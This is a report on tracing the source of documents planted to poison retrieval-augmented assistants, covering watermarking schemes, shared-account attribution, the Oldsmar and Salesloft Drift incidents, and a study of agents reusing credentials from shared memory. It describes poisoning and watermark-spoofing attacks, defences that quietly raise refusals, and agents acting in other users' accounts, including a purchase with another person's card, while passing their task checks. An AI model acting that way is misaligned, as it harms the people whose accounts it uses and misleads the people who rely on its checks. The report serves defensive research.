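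It is unknown how many published results hide refusals. *Protection Is Not One Event* reviewed 118 papers, of which 92% reported that their defence improved protection. Attack success and related integrity scores were the most common type of measure, appearing in 61 papers. Only 49% of the papers measured how well the system still did its ordinary job, which would reveal excessive refusals. The survey covers privacy and copyright as well as poisoning, and it didn't count refusals, so it shows only that the problem could be common. Researchers could settle the question for their own defences by counting the refusals in the answers they already have and publishing the share of questions refused.

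## Ward: watermarks in a document collection

In the building-regulations test, text lost its link to a file when LightRAG rewrote it. A hash or a signed record (the method RAGShield uses) applies to a whole file, so it also can't trace a paragraph that somebody copies into another file. A watermark is a hidden statistical or factual pattern in the text itself, so it can remain in the text after copying.

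In *Ward*, Jovanović, Staab and colleagues (2024) watermarked a collection of documents so that its owner could find out whether another RAG system had copied it. They presented the method at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. It gave the right answer in all their main tests. But Ward tracks texts that leave a collection, so it can't show who planted a document in one. A watermark that identifies a language model's user could sometimes help find that person, although no major provider says it uses one.

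### What a watermark can show

People use watermarks to answer three different questions:

| Question | Who adds the watermark | Does the answer help find who planted a document? |
|---|---|---|
| Did another system copy our collection? | The collection's owner | No |
| Did a certain language model write this text? | The model's provider | Very little, unless each user has a separate watermark |
| Which recipient's copy leaked? | Whoever sends out the copies | Sometimes, if the attacker started from one of those copies |

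Learning that a language model wrote the false refund policy wouldn't narrow the search much, because honest employees also write policies with AI. And the model may not have written the original text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text can carry a model's watermark even if someone used the model only to translate or summarise it.

A separate watermark for each recipient can be more useful. Suppose the appliance company sends its real refund policy to 40 retailers, with slightly different wording in each copy. An attacker changes "30 days" to "180 days" in one copy and uploads it. Nearly all the wording is unchanged, so the watermark still identifies the retailer who received that copy. The retailer may have published the copy or lost it, but the company knows which retailer to ask.

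A watermark that survives edits can mislead a reader who takes it as proof that a text is genuine. An attacker can change the critical words and keep the original source's watermark, an attack that Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call piggyback spoofing in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*. They combine a durable watermark with a fragile one that edits damage. If a detector finds only the durable one, somebody has probably altered the text.

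### Counting favoured tokens

Ward uses a common type of watermark that works through word choice. A language model writes one token at a time, and several tokens would usually fit. At each step, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which part of the vocabulary is "favoured", and the model becomes slightly more likely to pick a token from that part. The text looks ordinary to a reader, but anyone with the key can work out which tokens were favoured and count how many appear.

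An unmarked text contains some favoured tokens by chance. The test measures how far the count exceeds that number:

*z* = (*g* − *pT*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)*T*)

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *g* is the number of favoured tokens and *p* is the share of favoured tokens expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of the favoured-token count in unmarked text.

If a key favours half the vocabulary, an unmarked text of 200 tokens (about 150 words) would contain about 100 favoured tokens by chance. If a text has 130, then *z* = (130 − 100) / √50, or about 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score this high.

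That isn't the probability that this text is unmarked. If the investigator has good reason to think the author never used the model, even a result this unusual might be a coincidence.

### How Ward tests a suspected system

Ward's owner needs no access to the other system's files, only the ability to ask it questions:

1. Before publishing the documents, the owner has a language model reword each one with the watermark. The key favours a quarter of the vocabulary.
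2. When the owner suspects a system of copying the collection, a program writes an ordinary question about each document.
3. The owner puts these questions to the system. If it holds the documents, it retrieves them, and its answers reuse some of their wording.
4. The owner pools all the answers, ignores repeated sequences of tokens, and runs one test on the total.

The method needs pooling because the answering model rewrites what it retrieves, which removes most of the watermark. A single answer may have too few extra favoured tokens to prove anything. But 100 answers of 400 tokens each contain 40,000 tokens, of which about 10,000 would be favoured by chance, with a standard deviation of 87. A *z* of 4 therefore takes only 10,347 favoured tokens, or 25.9% instead of the 25% expected by chance.

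The questions have to be written from the original documents. When Jovanović and colleagues wrote them from the watermarked versions, false positives rose drastically because the questions carried the watermark's pattern into the answers.

The researchers built a set of test articles about invented people and events, which no language model could have learned about in training. The owner had 200 documents. In the easier setting, no two articles in the store covered the same facts. In the harder one, groups of four articles by different AI authors covered the same events, as happens with news. The tests used three answering models and two sets of instructions, one of which told the model not to repeat its sources word for word or reveal what they were.

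Across both settings, Jovanović and colleagues checked 60 systems that held the collection and 60 that didn't, and Ward classified all 120 correctly. The weakest result for a system with the documents had about a one in a billion chance of arising by chance. Among the systems without them, the most suspicious result had about a 1 in 700 chance, well short of Ward's 1 in 32,000 threshold for an accusation.

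A simpler method was to ask each system a question that should have been answerable only from the owner's article. It made no mistakes in the easier setting, but it failed when other articles contained the same facts. In one set of runs, it wrongly flagged every system that didn't have the collection. Ward avoids this mistake because it tests the wording of the answers instead of the facts in them.

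Ward reached full accuracy with at most 80 documents and one question per document, and the questions cost less than a dollar. It also worked with a real retriever, which found the intended article 93.6% of the time. It still worked when the researchers prevented the model from copying any ten tokens in a row. The signal was weaker if the system had copied only part of the collection.

A positive result doesn't identify who copied the documents, because the suspected system might have collected them from a third website that had copied them first.

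The rewording is also risky for documents whose exact wording matters. In a sample of 100 documents, an AI judge rated the reworded versions almost as high in quality as the originals, with averages of 0.898 and 0.903. One changed refund period could go unnoticed in that average, so the appliance company would need to check every number before publishing.

### RAG-WM and invented facts

RAG-WM also protects a collection from copying, but its watermark is an invented relation between two real things. The owner plants it in the collection and later asks the suspected system about it. *SentinelRAG* (2026) reproduces an example in which the planted text describes a business as a "member" of a Swedish singer. A genuine source is unlikely to contain this claim, so a system that repeats it has probably copied the collection.

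An invented fact has some advantages over Ward's pattern. It should survive rewording, because a paraphrase normally keeps the claim. It also avoids the problem of several articles sharing the same facts, since nobody else would have written the invented one.

But this means the owner is poisoning their own store. The example in *SentinelRAG* repeats its false claim in sentence after sentence, much like a text designed to appear in the search results. If the owner's own assistant searches the same documents, it could give an honest user the false claim as an answer. A traceback method like RAGOrigin would probably flag the text, and an investigator who didn't know about the watermark could mistake it for an attack. Ward's rewording, by contrast, is meant to add no false claims.

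The planted text is also easy for a reader to spot. *Who Stole Your Data?* (2025) describes a less conspicuous version, which weaves several statements into an existing document. A language model then writes a question whose answer requires both the original document and the added statements.

A company could try marking all its own documents with either kind of watermark and treating any unmarked document in the store as suspicious. A list of hashes of approved documents does this more reliably and works even on a notice of two lines.

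### Linking a text to a user's account

The watermark most relevant to a planted document is one that identifies the person who asked a language model to write it. A provider could do this by giving every customer a separate key. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that the provider would then only have to check which key matches a text.

This could have helped in the original refund case, where the trace ended at a buyer's stolen account. If the thief had used a commercial assistant to write the false policy, the company could have sent the text to the assistant's provider, whose test might have matched it to a customer with a name and a payment card. That customer's account is separate from the stolen one, so it could help identify a thief who had hidden their identity in the company's system.

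The match would show which account generated the text, but somebody else might have found the text online and planted it. The account could also be stolen, or several people could use it, as happened with the shared password at the Oldsmar water plant.

Other designs hide a user number in the text itself. *PersonaMark* (2024) encodes the number in sentence structure, and a database links the recovered number to a user. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) formally defines a tracing function, which takes a text and returns the (possibly empty) set of users whose outputs went into it. The paper also considers users who collude by combining their outputs to confuse the trace.

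*HiMark* (2026) fits a 32-bit number, enough to identify about 4.3 billion users, into 300 tokens of text, and reports 90% extraction accuracy after paraphrasing. If this means that 90% of the bits are correct, about three of the 32 will be wrong on average. The damaged number would probably still be closest to the right user's number if there were 10,000 users, but with a billion, many other users' numbers would be just as close.

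The largest providers say they don't identify users this way. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) states that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything about a user, an organisation or a chat. According to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026), OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. Outsiders can't confirm such statements by examining texts. Nemecek and colleagues explain that a system with one key for everyone looks the same from outside as a system with one key per customer, and they recommend independent audits of how providers manage their keys.

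### False matches among 10,000 users

Testing many keys makes a chance match much more likely. Suppose a provider has 10,000 users, each with their own key, and tests all the keys on a 200-token text that none of those users generated. The table shows how many keys would match by chance at different thresholds, again assuming each key favours half the vocabulary.

| Favoured tokens required, out of 200 | Chance of a false match per key | Expected false matches among 10,000 users |
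|---|---|---|
| 117 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 122 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 130 | 1 in 90,000 | 0.11 |
| 134 | 1 in a million | 0.01 |

With 10,000 users, a test with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 100 innocent people. Even at 130 favoured tokens, there is about a 10% chance that at least one innocent user would match. With 100 million users, about 1,100 innocent users would match.

An investigator can make a false match less likely by identifying suspects before testing keys. If other evidence narrows the list to six people, testing only their keys at the 130-token threshold gives about a 1 in 15,000 chance of a false match.

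The formula also assumes that every key behaves like an average one. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, tested this assumption with 1,000 keys for each of several watermarks, on 10,000 unmarked texts at a time. They set the threshold so that 1% of the texts should match. For three common methods, including the type that Ward uses, roughly one key in ten matched more than 1.5% of ordinary web text or computer code. If a key happens to favour common word pairs, even unmarked text contains too many favoured tokens.

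If each user has their own key, the same users could therefore be falsely suspected repeatedly. Dao and colleagues give an extreme example in which 90% of keys never match unmarked text and the other 10% match a tenth of it. The average false-match rate is still 1%, but among 10,000 users, 1,000 would account for all the false matches.

Their remedy is a much stricter threshold. To keep the overall risk below 1%, the provider accepts only results that would occur by chance less than once in 40,000 tries. With this threshold, no key exceeded the 1.5% limit for any watermark that has a formula for chance results. For the type of watermark Ward uses, the detection rate for marked 1,000-token texts fell only from 99.8% to 99.3%.

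This remedy doesn't work for the main detector of SynthID, Google's watermark, because that detector has no such formula. Its threshold is set from a sample of unmarked text, so it can fail on other kinds of text. When Dao and colleagues set the threshold on web pages and tested it on Python code, the detector produced too many false positives with every key, and averaged across keys, it flagged over a third of the unmarked code. A company's document store, with its price lists, forms and contracts, could also differ a great deal from the sample. Dao and colleagues suspect that Google uses this detector in practice but couldn't confirm it.

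### Short, reworded and unmarked texts

Ward can pool 200 answers, but an investigator with a planted document may have only one short paragraph. The false part of a PoisonedRAG text is about 30 words, or 40 tokens. If 65% of those tokens are favoured, as in the earlier example, *z* is only 1.9, and a score that high happens by chance about once in 35 tries. Among 10,000 users, that would mean nearly 300 false matches. If the attacker only changes "30" to "180" in a genuine policy, the new text is too short to test.

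Tests show that real watermarks are also easier to detect in longer passages. According to Rijo, OpenAI's textGrain watermark was detectable in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false positive rate of 1%. Nemecek and colleagues got lower rates with the public version of SynthID on two open models, with 39% at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On code, their detector did little better than guessing. Watermarks are also hard to detect in factual text such as company policies, which contain many dates and product names that a model can write in only a few ways.

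Rewording weakens the signal further. Detection of textGrain fell to 17% after a quarter of the words changed. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* found that a watermark was still detectable after people had thoroughly paraphrased the text. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, however, detection required 800 tokens on average, about 20 times the length of PoisonedRAG's false paragraph.

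An attacker can also use an open model that adds no watermark, or write the text by hand, leaving no watermark for a provider to detect. A negative result therefore doesn't clear a suspect. Anthropic's detector also can't recognise text from another company's model, which would be watermarked with a different key or not watermarked.

### Who marks text today

Google has watermarked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. Anthropic now watermarks text from its current Claude models worldwide, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It warns that the watermark may be unreliable for six older models at non-default settings. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for regulators, police, researchers, journalists and certain other organisations.

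On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would add watermarks to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Customers anywhere who build on its models could turn on watermarks for some models. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

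The companies are responding to Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a machine-readable form. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. The duty now applies to both older and new systems. Systems placed on the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, while the amendment gave those already on sale until 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

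Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. About 190 organisations, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, have signed a voluntary code on how to comply. City AM's *Even Claude says AI watermarking is no ‘silver bullet’* reports that Elon Musk's xAI has not signed, but the company still has to obey the Act.

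The rules exempt "very short text", according to Information Age, and some planted passages may be short enough to qualify. For longer passages, the required mark only has to disclose that the content is artificial, so a provider can comply without being able to link a poisoned document to any account.

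## Oldsmar: one password for a whole plant

Even tracing a document to an account may not identify the person who uploaded it. On 5 February 2021, the setting for lye, a caustic chemical, rose more than a hundredfold at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida. The plant's computers reportedly all had the same password for remote access. Officials blamed a hacker, but two years later the FBI said it couldn't confirm there had been one, and the former city manager said an employee had probably changed the setting by accident.

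An investigator has much the same problem as at Oldsmar if a planted document leads to a shared account, meaning one credential used by several people or programs. The Oldsmar case itself involved no AI and no poisoned documents.

### From a hacker to a possible typing error

The first official account, *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, 2021), describes two remote logins by an "unknown suspect". The first, at 8:00 a.m., was brief and worried nobody, because supervisors regularly logged in remotely. During the second, at 1:30 p.m., an operator saw the remote user open the chemical controls and raise the lye setting. The operator immediately lowered it.

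The sheriff said the setting had risen from about 100 parts per million to 11,100, according to Snopes' *Was a Florida Water Treatment Plant Hacked?*. PBS's *Hack exposes vulnerability of cash-strapped U.S. water plants* reported that he didn't know whether the hacker was in the United States or abroad, and that he said nobody related to a plant employee was a suspect.

According to a report by the FBI, the sheriff's office and other agencies, one remote-access password worked on every computer at the plant, and there seemed to be no firewall between those computers and the internet. Massachusetts passed the report's findings on to its own water companies in *Notice to Public Water Suppliers*.

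CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later changed its account. Its advisory *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* (2021) originally said that unidentified actors had gained unauthorised access, possibly through the remote-access program TeamViewer. The later version still says this but adds, in the same paragraph, that the FBI couldn't confirm a targeted intrusion. The page's list of revisions doesn't mention the change.

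In March 2023, Al Braithwaite, who was city manager during the incident, called it a "non-event" at a conference. According to the Tampa Bay Times' *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023), he said the FBI's main theory was that the employee who reported the change had accidentally caused it while "banging on his keyboard". The FBI told the newspaper only that it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. The sheriff's office said its investigation was still open.

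The FBI's statement that it couldn't confirm an intrusion is weaker than Braithwaite's claim that none occurred. ABC Action News' headline, *FBI and former city manager say Oldsmar cyberattack never happened*, attributes the stronger claim to both. Braithwaite was relaying a theory second-hand, and the FBI hasn't published the evidence behind it.

There is some evidence for each explanation. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* mentions a report that email addresses and passwords from two of the city's domains had leaked days earlier. It also quotes an early analysis by WaterISAC, a security organisation for water utilities, which suggested that an operator might have meant to change 100 to 110 or 111 and failed to delete the old zeros. Typing 111 in front of two leftover zeros gives 11,100, the sheriff's figure. An attacker could also have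 entered that number, but had no obvious reason to choose it.

Separate passwords might not have solved the case. If the employee changed the setting from a keyboard at the plant, there was no intruder's login to trace, and the investigators went wrong before they asked who was using the account. But if the remote login at 1:30 was real, personal accounts would have let them know which employee to question first.

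### What a log entry proves

Suppose 12 people at the appliance company share an account for uploading documents, and the log shows that this account uploaded the false refund policy. If the log is accurate, someone who knew the password, or a program that had it stored, uploaded the policy. The person could be any of the 12 or anyone who got the password from them, such as a former colleague or a thief.

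*Normal and Easy* (Song, Faklaris and colleagues, 2019) surveyed US workers about sharing accounts. One retail worker described almost this situation, in which somebody had entered wrong information in a shared financial account and the company couldn't find out who.

The investigator then needs evidence from outside the account:

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
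| Network address | The office, home or phone network that the upload came from | Everyone in an office may have the same outside address, and a relay service can hide the real one |
| Device | The computer that sent the file | Colleagues may share the computer, or an intruder may control it remotely |
| Shift roster | Who was supposed to be at work | People swap shifts, and some can upload from home |
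| Second login factor | Whose phone received a code or approved the login | The phone's owner may have read the code out to a colleague |

The second factor looks like the strongest of these, but it works badly on shared accounts. Workers told Song and colleagues that they sometimes had to wait for the coworker with the right phone before they could log in. That coworker may approve several logins a day without asking what they are for. Only 13% of the shared accounts in the survey had a second factor.

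### Twelve suspects and one clue

Before looking at other evidence, the investigator has no reason to suspect one of the 12 more than another. If nobody else has the password, each has a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, of being responsible.

The investigator then finds that the upload came through a certain home internet provider. Records from the employees' personal email accounts show that 60% of employee A's evening logins come through this provider, compared with 6% of the other employees'. The clue is therefore ten times likelier if A made the upload than if one of the others did. Bayes' rule gives A's new probability:

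P(A | clue) = 10 × P(A) / (10 × P(A) + 1 − P(A))

With P(A) = 1/12, this is 10/21, or 48%. The clue makes A the main suspect by far, but it is still slightly more likely that one of the other 11 did it. A manager who heard "ten times likelier" might think the odds are ten to one that A did it, a probability of 91%. That would be right only if A had been as likely as the other 11 combined before the clue.

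The figure falls again if an outsider may have the password:

| Chance that an outsider did it, before the clue | A's probability before the clue | A's probability after the clue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 48% |
| 20% | 7% | 42% |
| 50% | 4% | 30% |
| 50%, and the outsider would have used A's home computer | 4% | 7% |

In the first three rows, an outsider is assumed to be no more likely than A's colleagues to use this provider. In the last row, the outsider has taken over A's home computer, so the clue fits A and the outsider equally well. It rules out most of the colleagues but hardly helps to decide between A and the outsider.

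A second clue of the same strength would raise A's probability from 48% to 90% if the two clues were independent, but often they aren't. If the upload came from A's home computer, the provider and the device would both point to A, even if someone else was controlling the computer. Counting them as separate clues would therefore exaggerate the case against A.

The number of people with the password matters as much as the clue. If there are no outsiders, the same clue gives A a probability of 71% with five people and 20% with 40. An investigator should therefore find out who had the password before looking for clues about any one person. This can be difficult, because people share passwords without recording it.

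The earlier steps of the trace can be wrong too. If each of the four steps from the answer to the account is 90% reliable, and the last step, from the account to a person, gives A a probability of 48%, the chance that A planted the text that caused the wrong answer is about 31%.

### How many people share passwords?

The best-known figure on login sharing comes from medicine. In *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, Hassidim, Korach and colleagues (2017) asked medical staff whether a colleague had ever given them a login. Of 299 people, 220 (74%) said yes, including all 45 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 58% of the nurses. Those who said how many logins they had received averaged almost five.

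The true rate among medical staff could be much lower. The survey was in Hebrew, ran from 2014 to 2015 and recruited partly through Facebook. Only about one in eight of the estimated 2,500 people who saw it took part, and people who had shared logins may have been more interested in answering. But even if none of those who didn't take part had ever received a colleague's login, the rate among everyone who saw the survey would still be about 9%.

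Survey results from other workplaces vary widely, partly because the surveys ask different questions. Song and colleagues cite a 2019 survey, representative of the US population, in which 34% of 1,507 adults said they shared passwords or accounts with co-workers. The *Ponemon Authentication Report* from the same year gives a figure of 69%. The Ponemon Institute produced it with Yubico, a company that sells login devices.

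Song and colleagues' own survey is more useful for judging how hard attribution would be, because it asked about individual accounts. Its 288 participants shared an average of 11 accounts each, but this isn't an average for all workers, because every participant shared at least one. About 30% shared a Google Drive account and 18% a Dropbox account, which a document assistant might well search. The researchers asked them to count only accounts with a common login, not single files shared between separate accounts. Of the 814 accounts that participants described in detail, 55% had at most five users and 20% had more than ten.

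Newer surveys suggest that outsiders often have passwords too. In late 2025, the insurance broker Gallagher polled 2,000 British and Irish employees and found that one in five had shared work logins with someone outside their organisation. PasswordManager.com's *4 in 10 workers hack former employer passwords for personal use* (August 2025) found that 40% of workers had used a former employer's password after leaving. Of these, 60% said the password still worked because nobody had changed it. Both companies benefit from worries about security, which is a reason for some caution about their numbers. Song and colleagues, who had nothing to sell, also found that in 19% of responses, the remaining staff did nothing about the shared account when someone left.

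A thief may be able to work out a shared password from one stolen elsewhere. In *Understanding How People Share Passwords*, a 2024 survey of 300 Americans, almost a third had protected a shared account with one of their personal passwords or a variant of it. If an employee did the same with the company's upload account, an outsider could get in using a password leaked from a shopping site, and nobody at the company would know to suspect an outsider.

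Some water plants have continued to share passwords since Oldsmar. *Drinking Water Systems to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2024), an alert from the US Environmental Protection Agency, reports that inspectors found some systems using a single login for all staff, and some where former employees still had access. The alert doesn't give numbers for either problem.

### Rules against sharing, and why people break them

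Three well-known sets of American and industry rules deal with this problem:

- The security rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires a unique name or number for each user of systems with electronic patient records, so that the organisation can track what each user does.
- PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, allows shared accounts only as exceptions. The company must confirm each person's identity before giving access, and must be able to attribute every action to an individual.
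- The control catalogue of NIST, the US standards agency, calls for unique identification of users. Where a shared account is unavoidable, one of its controls has people log in individually before they can use it.

These rules may not cover an ordinary folder of company policies. The appliance company could still copy NIST's approach by keeping the upload account's password in a program that each of the 12 employees has to log into. The program's log would show who had opened the account just before the false policy appeared. This works only if nobody can get the password any other way, so the company has to change it first.

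Rules alone don't stop people from sharing logins. In the survey by Hassidim and colleagues, 77% of students said they had used a colleague's login because they needed the system for their work but had no account of their own. Medical students in Israel can change departments every week, and getting an account is slow. Hassidim and colleagues argue that strict rules on individual accounts can therefore lead to more sharing and less security. They propose letting junior staff carry out a single urgent action with full permissions under their own name, which would automatically send a message to a senior doctor or security officer.

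Outside hospitals, people often share accounts because it suits the work. Song and colleagues found that the most common reason, given for 49% of accounts, was to have one central place for work and information. Other reasons were to run a company's official account together (40%) and to have fewer logins to remember (33%). Only 18% were shared to save money. If a company bans sharing without replacing what the shared account does, employees will probably keep sharing passwords informally, as one participant in the study did by keeping theirs on a whiteboard.

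A shared folder with a separate account for each person meets most of these needs. Everyone sees the same files, and the upload log contains 12 names instead of one. The log could still show the wrong name if someone lends or loses a password, but the investigator starts with one main suspect.

### AI agents behind one account

The same problem arises when employees ask an AI agent to upload documents for them. In the simplest set-up, the agent has one service account. If 12 people use the agent, the upload log shows the same account for all of them. Most of the other evidence is lost too, because every upload comes from the same server and network address and can happen at any hour. Only the agent's own records can link an upload to the person who asked for it.

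Giving the agent each employee's login instead can produce a worse error, because the log may name somebody who was not involved in the upload. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied agents that serve many people and save notes, including login details, in a shared memory. They tested the agents in a simulated set of apps with 99 users. In the main set-up, searching the memory returned another user's login for 85% of the apps that a task required.

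The agents rarely used these logins under ordinary conditions. One model, given notes that described earlier sessions, never used them in 60 runs. For a harder test, So and colleagues designed a memory that lacked the user's own login for one app and presented someone else's as the user's. All seven models acted in the other person's account in 80% to 94% of runs, and changed something there in up to 43%. The test shows what can happen when the memory is badly organised, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

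To an investigator, such a case would look much like credential theft, although nobody stole the credential. Testing whether the agent completed its task may not reveal the mistake. In 29 runs, the agent passed the official check while using another person's account. One agent used somebody else's saved card to buy the earbuds its user wanted.

Naming the owner in each note, with the notes otherwise identical, cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. Much of the misuse returned when the notes named the wrong owner, so the name has to come from the login system and not from the agent's guess. Only separating the memory by user kept other people's logins out of the search results, which is why So and colleagues treat these labels as an addition to access controls.

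The study didn't test agents that upload documents through a common service account, but the remedy should be similar. The document's provenance record needs to name both the service account and the employee who made the request, with the employee's name taken from their own login. In its catalogue, NIST already asks organisations to link each user's identity to the programs acting for that user. This gets harder when another company's agent uploads the document, because the two companies have to agree on how agents identify themselves and the people they act for. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the gaps that still need work.

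Even a correct record of who requested an upload may name an innocent person. An employee might ask the agent to summarise a supplier's web page and save the result, and the page might contain the false 180-day refund period. The record would show that the employee made the request, but the investigator would also need the agent's log of the pages it read to find where the number came from.

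## Salesloft Drift: stolen and replaced access tokens

In August 2025, thieves used stolen access tokens to copy customer data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat program for company websites, which the sales-software firm Salesloft owns. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, the online service where they keep customer records and support conversations. An access token is a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password, so anyone with Drift's token for a company could do whatever Drift could do in that company's Salesforce account.

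The thieves stole data and, as far as anyone has reported, didn't poison any. But with a token that had write permission, they could have planted a document, and the log would have recorded Drift as the uploader.

### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

The first known suspicious activity was on 22 March 2025, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, a page of security notices. Between March and June, the intruders downloaded program code from Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-storage service, and added a guest user. They then got into the servers that Drift rented from Amazon and took the tokens connecting Drift to its customers' other software. In September, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account or the Amazon servers. In a later summary, Salesloft said that the intruders used GitHub access tokens, but not where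 those tokens came from.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's threat researchers (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), says the thefts that followed ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, only 22 had publicly confirmed they were affected, according to a later Hacker News article.

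The thieves exported records of customers, sales, users and support cases. Larsen and colleagues think the thieves mainly wanted credentials, because they searched the exported text for passwords and keys to other services. Customers sometimes paste credentials into support messages. Cloudflare (2025), an internet-infrastructure company, found 104 of its own access tokens in the text stolen from it. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity with any of them. From the security company Palo Alto Networks, the thieves took mostly business contacts, sales account information and basic case data, according to its *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025).

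On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. This ended the thieves' access by that route, according to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025). But Google then found that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 28 August, Google advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesforce cut off all Salesloft products the same day, according to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*.

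Salesloft also replaced its own central keys, which made the affected tokens useless, and took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. Customers who had connected Drift with keys they managed themselves had to replace those keys one by one.

### What Cloudflare's logs showed

Cloudflare published an unusually detailed timeline of what the thieves did with Drift's credential in its Salesforce account:

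| Time (UTC) | Activity |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | First login, followed a second later by a request for a list of the kinds of data stored |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Lookup of how support cases are structured, then a broad query |
| 14 August | Counts of accounts, contacts and users, and a check of the system's usage limits |
| 16 August, 19:26 | Login and a count of the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11 | Login from a new address, then an export of the case text that took 3 minutes and 22 seconds |
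| 17 August, 11:15 | Deletion of the export job |

Deleting the job removed the main evidence of the export, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. Larsen and colleagues also found that the thieves' deletions hadn't affected the logs. An intruder who plants a document and then deletes the upload job might likewise fail to hide the upload, provided the account they use can't alter the log.

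Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, six days after the export and three days after those two companies had revoked the tokens.

The logs also didn't lead to a named person. Google calls the thieves UNC6395 and Cloudflare calls them GRUB1, but both names label a pattern of activity. In terms of the six links of a full trace, the investigators identified the account the thieves used and could connect its activity across many companies, but they haven't publicly identified who was using it.

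### Why a stolen token looks legitimate

An administrator who connects Drift to Salesforce approves the connection once. Salesforce then issues a token under OAuth, a common standard for giving one program access to another. Drift sends the token with every request, and Salesforce checks that it is valid, hasn't expired and permits the action. If it is an ordinary token, known as a bearer token, Salesforce doesn't check who is holding it.

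A second login factor doesn't help, because the administrator has already passed that check and the program can't complete it itself. Expiry may not help much either, because OAuth often uses both a short-lived access token and a longer-lived refresh token, which is used to get new access tokens. A thief with the refresh token can keep renewing their access, which is why Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke both kinds.

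The FBI describes a similar problem in a related campaign, where callers tricked employees into approving a malicious program. Salesforce itself issued the program's tokens, so the activity could look like that of a trusted integration.

Larsen and colleagues advised companies to check their logs for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user". The logs would have shown that name beside a document planted by a thief as well as beside anything Drift had genuinely added. Some companies instead connect such programs through an employee's personal account, so the log could name an employee who had only approved the connection two years earlier.

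The network address in the log can also expose the thief. Salesloft published the addresses that Drift used and told customers to treat successful connections from any other address as suspect. This check works better for programs than for people, whose addresses change when they travel or work from home. It would fail if the thief sent the requests from Drift's own servers.

### Which permissions allow poisoning?

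A token that can only read can't poison a store. The permissions to look for have different names in different services:

| Where the documents are | Permission to read | Permission that also allows changes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Files.Read.All | Files.ReadWrite.All |
| Google Drive | drive.readonly | drive |
| Salesforce | "Read" for that type of record | "Create" or "Edit" for that type of record |

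An attacker needs only the "Create" permission in Salesforce to plant a new record, but needs "Edit" to change "30 days" to "180 days" in an existing one. The edit is harder to notice because the record keeps its original author, as an altered chunk in McKinsey's Lilli would.

Neither Google nor Cloudflare listed the permissions of the stolen Drift tokens. The thieves could delete their own export job, but that doesn't show they could edit a support case. Salesloft's separate sales platform normally wrote to Salesforce. While the two were disconnected, Salesloft warned customers that the platform couldn't create records or update fields in Salesforce. Salesloft found no sign that the thieves had misused the platform's connection to Salesforce.

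Programs also often have more permissions than they need. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report from Google's incident-response company, gives the example of a program that only needs to read logs but could be given permission to edit or delete stored data. A company should therefore check each token's permissions, since they may go beyond what the program needs.

Suppose the appliance company's assistant also searches closed support cases. A thief whose stolen token has "Edit" permission could change the refund period in an employee's old reply, and the assistant might repeat the false period to customers. But customers write part of each case, so somebody could also add a false refund period by sending a message. Making tokens read-only wouldn't prevent this. The company would have to index only the employees' replies, or have someone review the cases before indexing them.

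### How often intruders start with stolen credentials

Two large reports published in 2026 found that stolen credentials had become a less common way for attackers to first get into systems. Verizon, a telecommunications company, analysed more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries (Security Point Break, 2026). The incidents happened between November 2024 and October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026).

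| First way in | Verizon, previous report | Verizon, 2026 report | Mandiant, 2024 | Mandiant, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or misused credentials | 22% | 13% | 16% | 9% |
| Software flaws | 20% | 31% | – | 32% |

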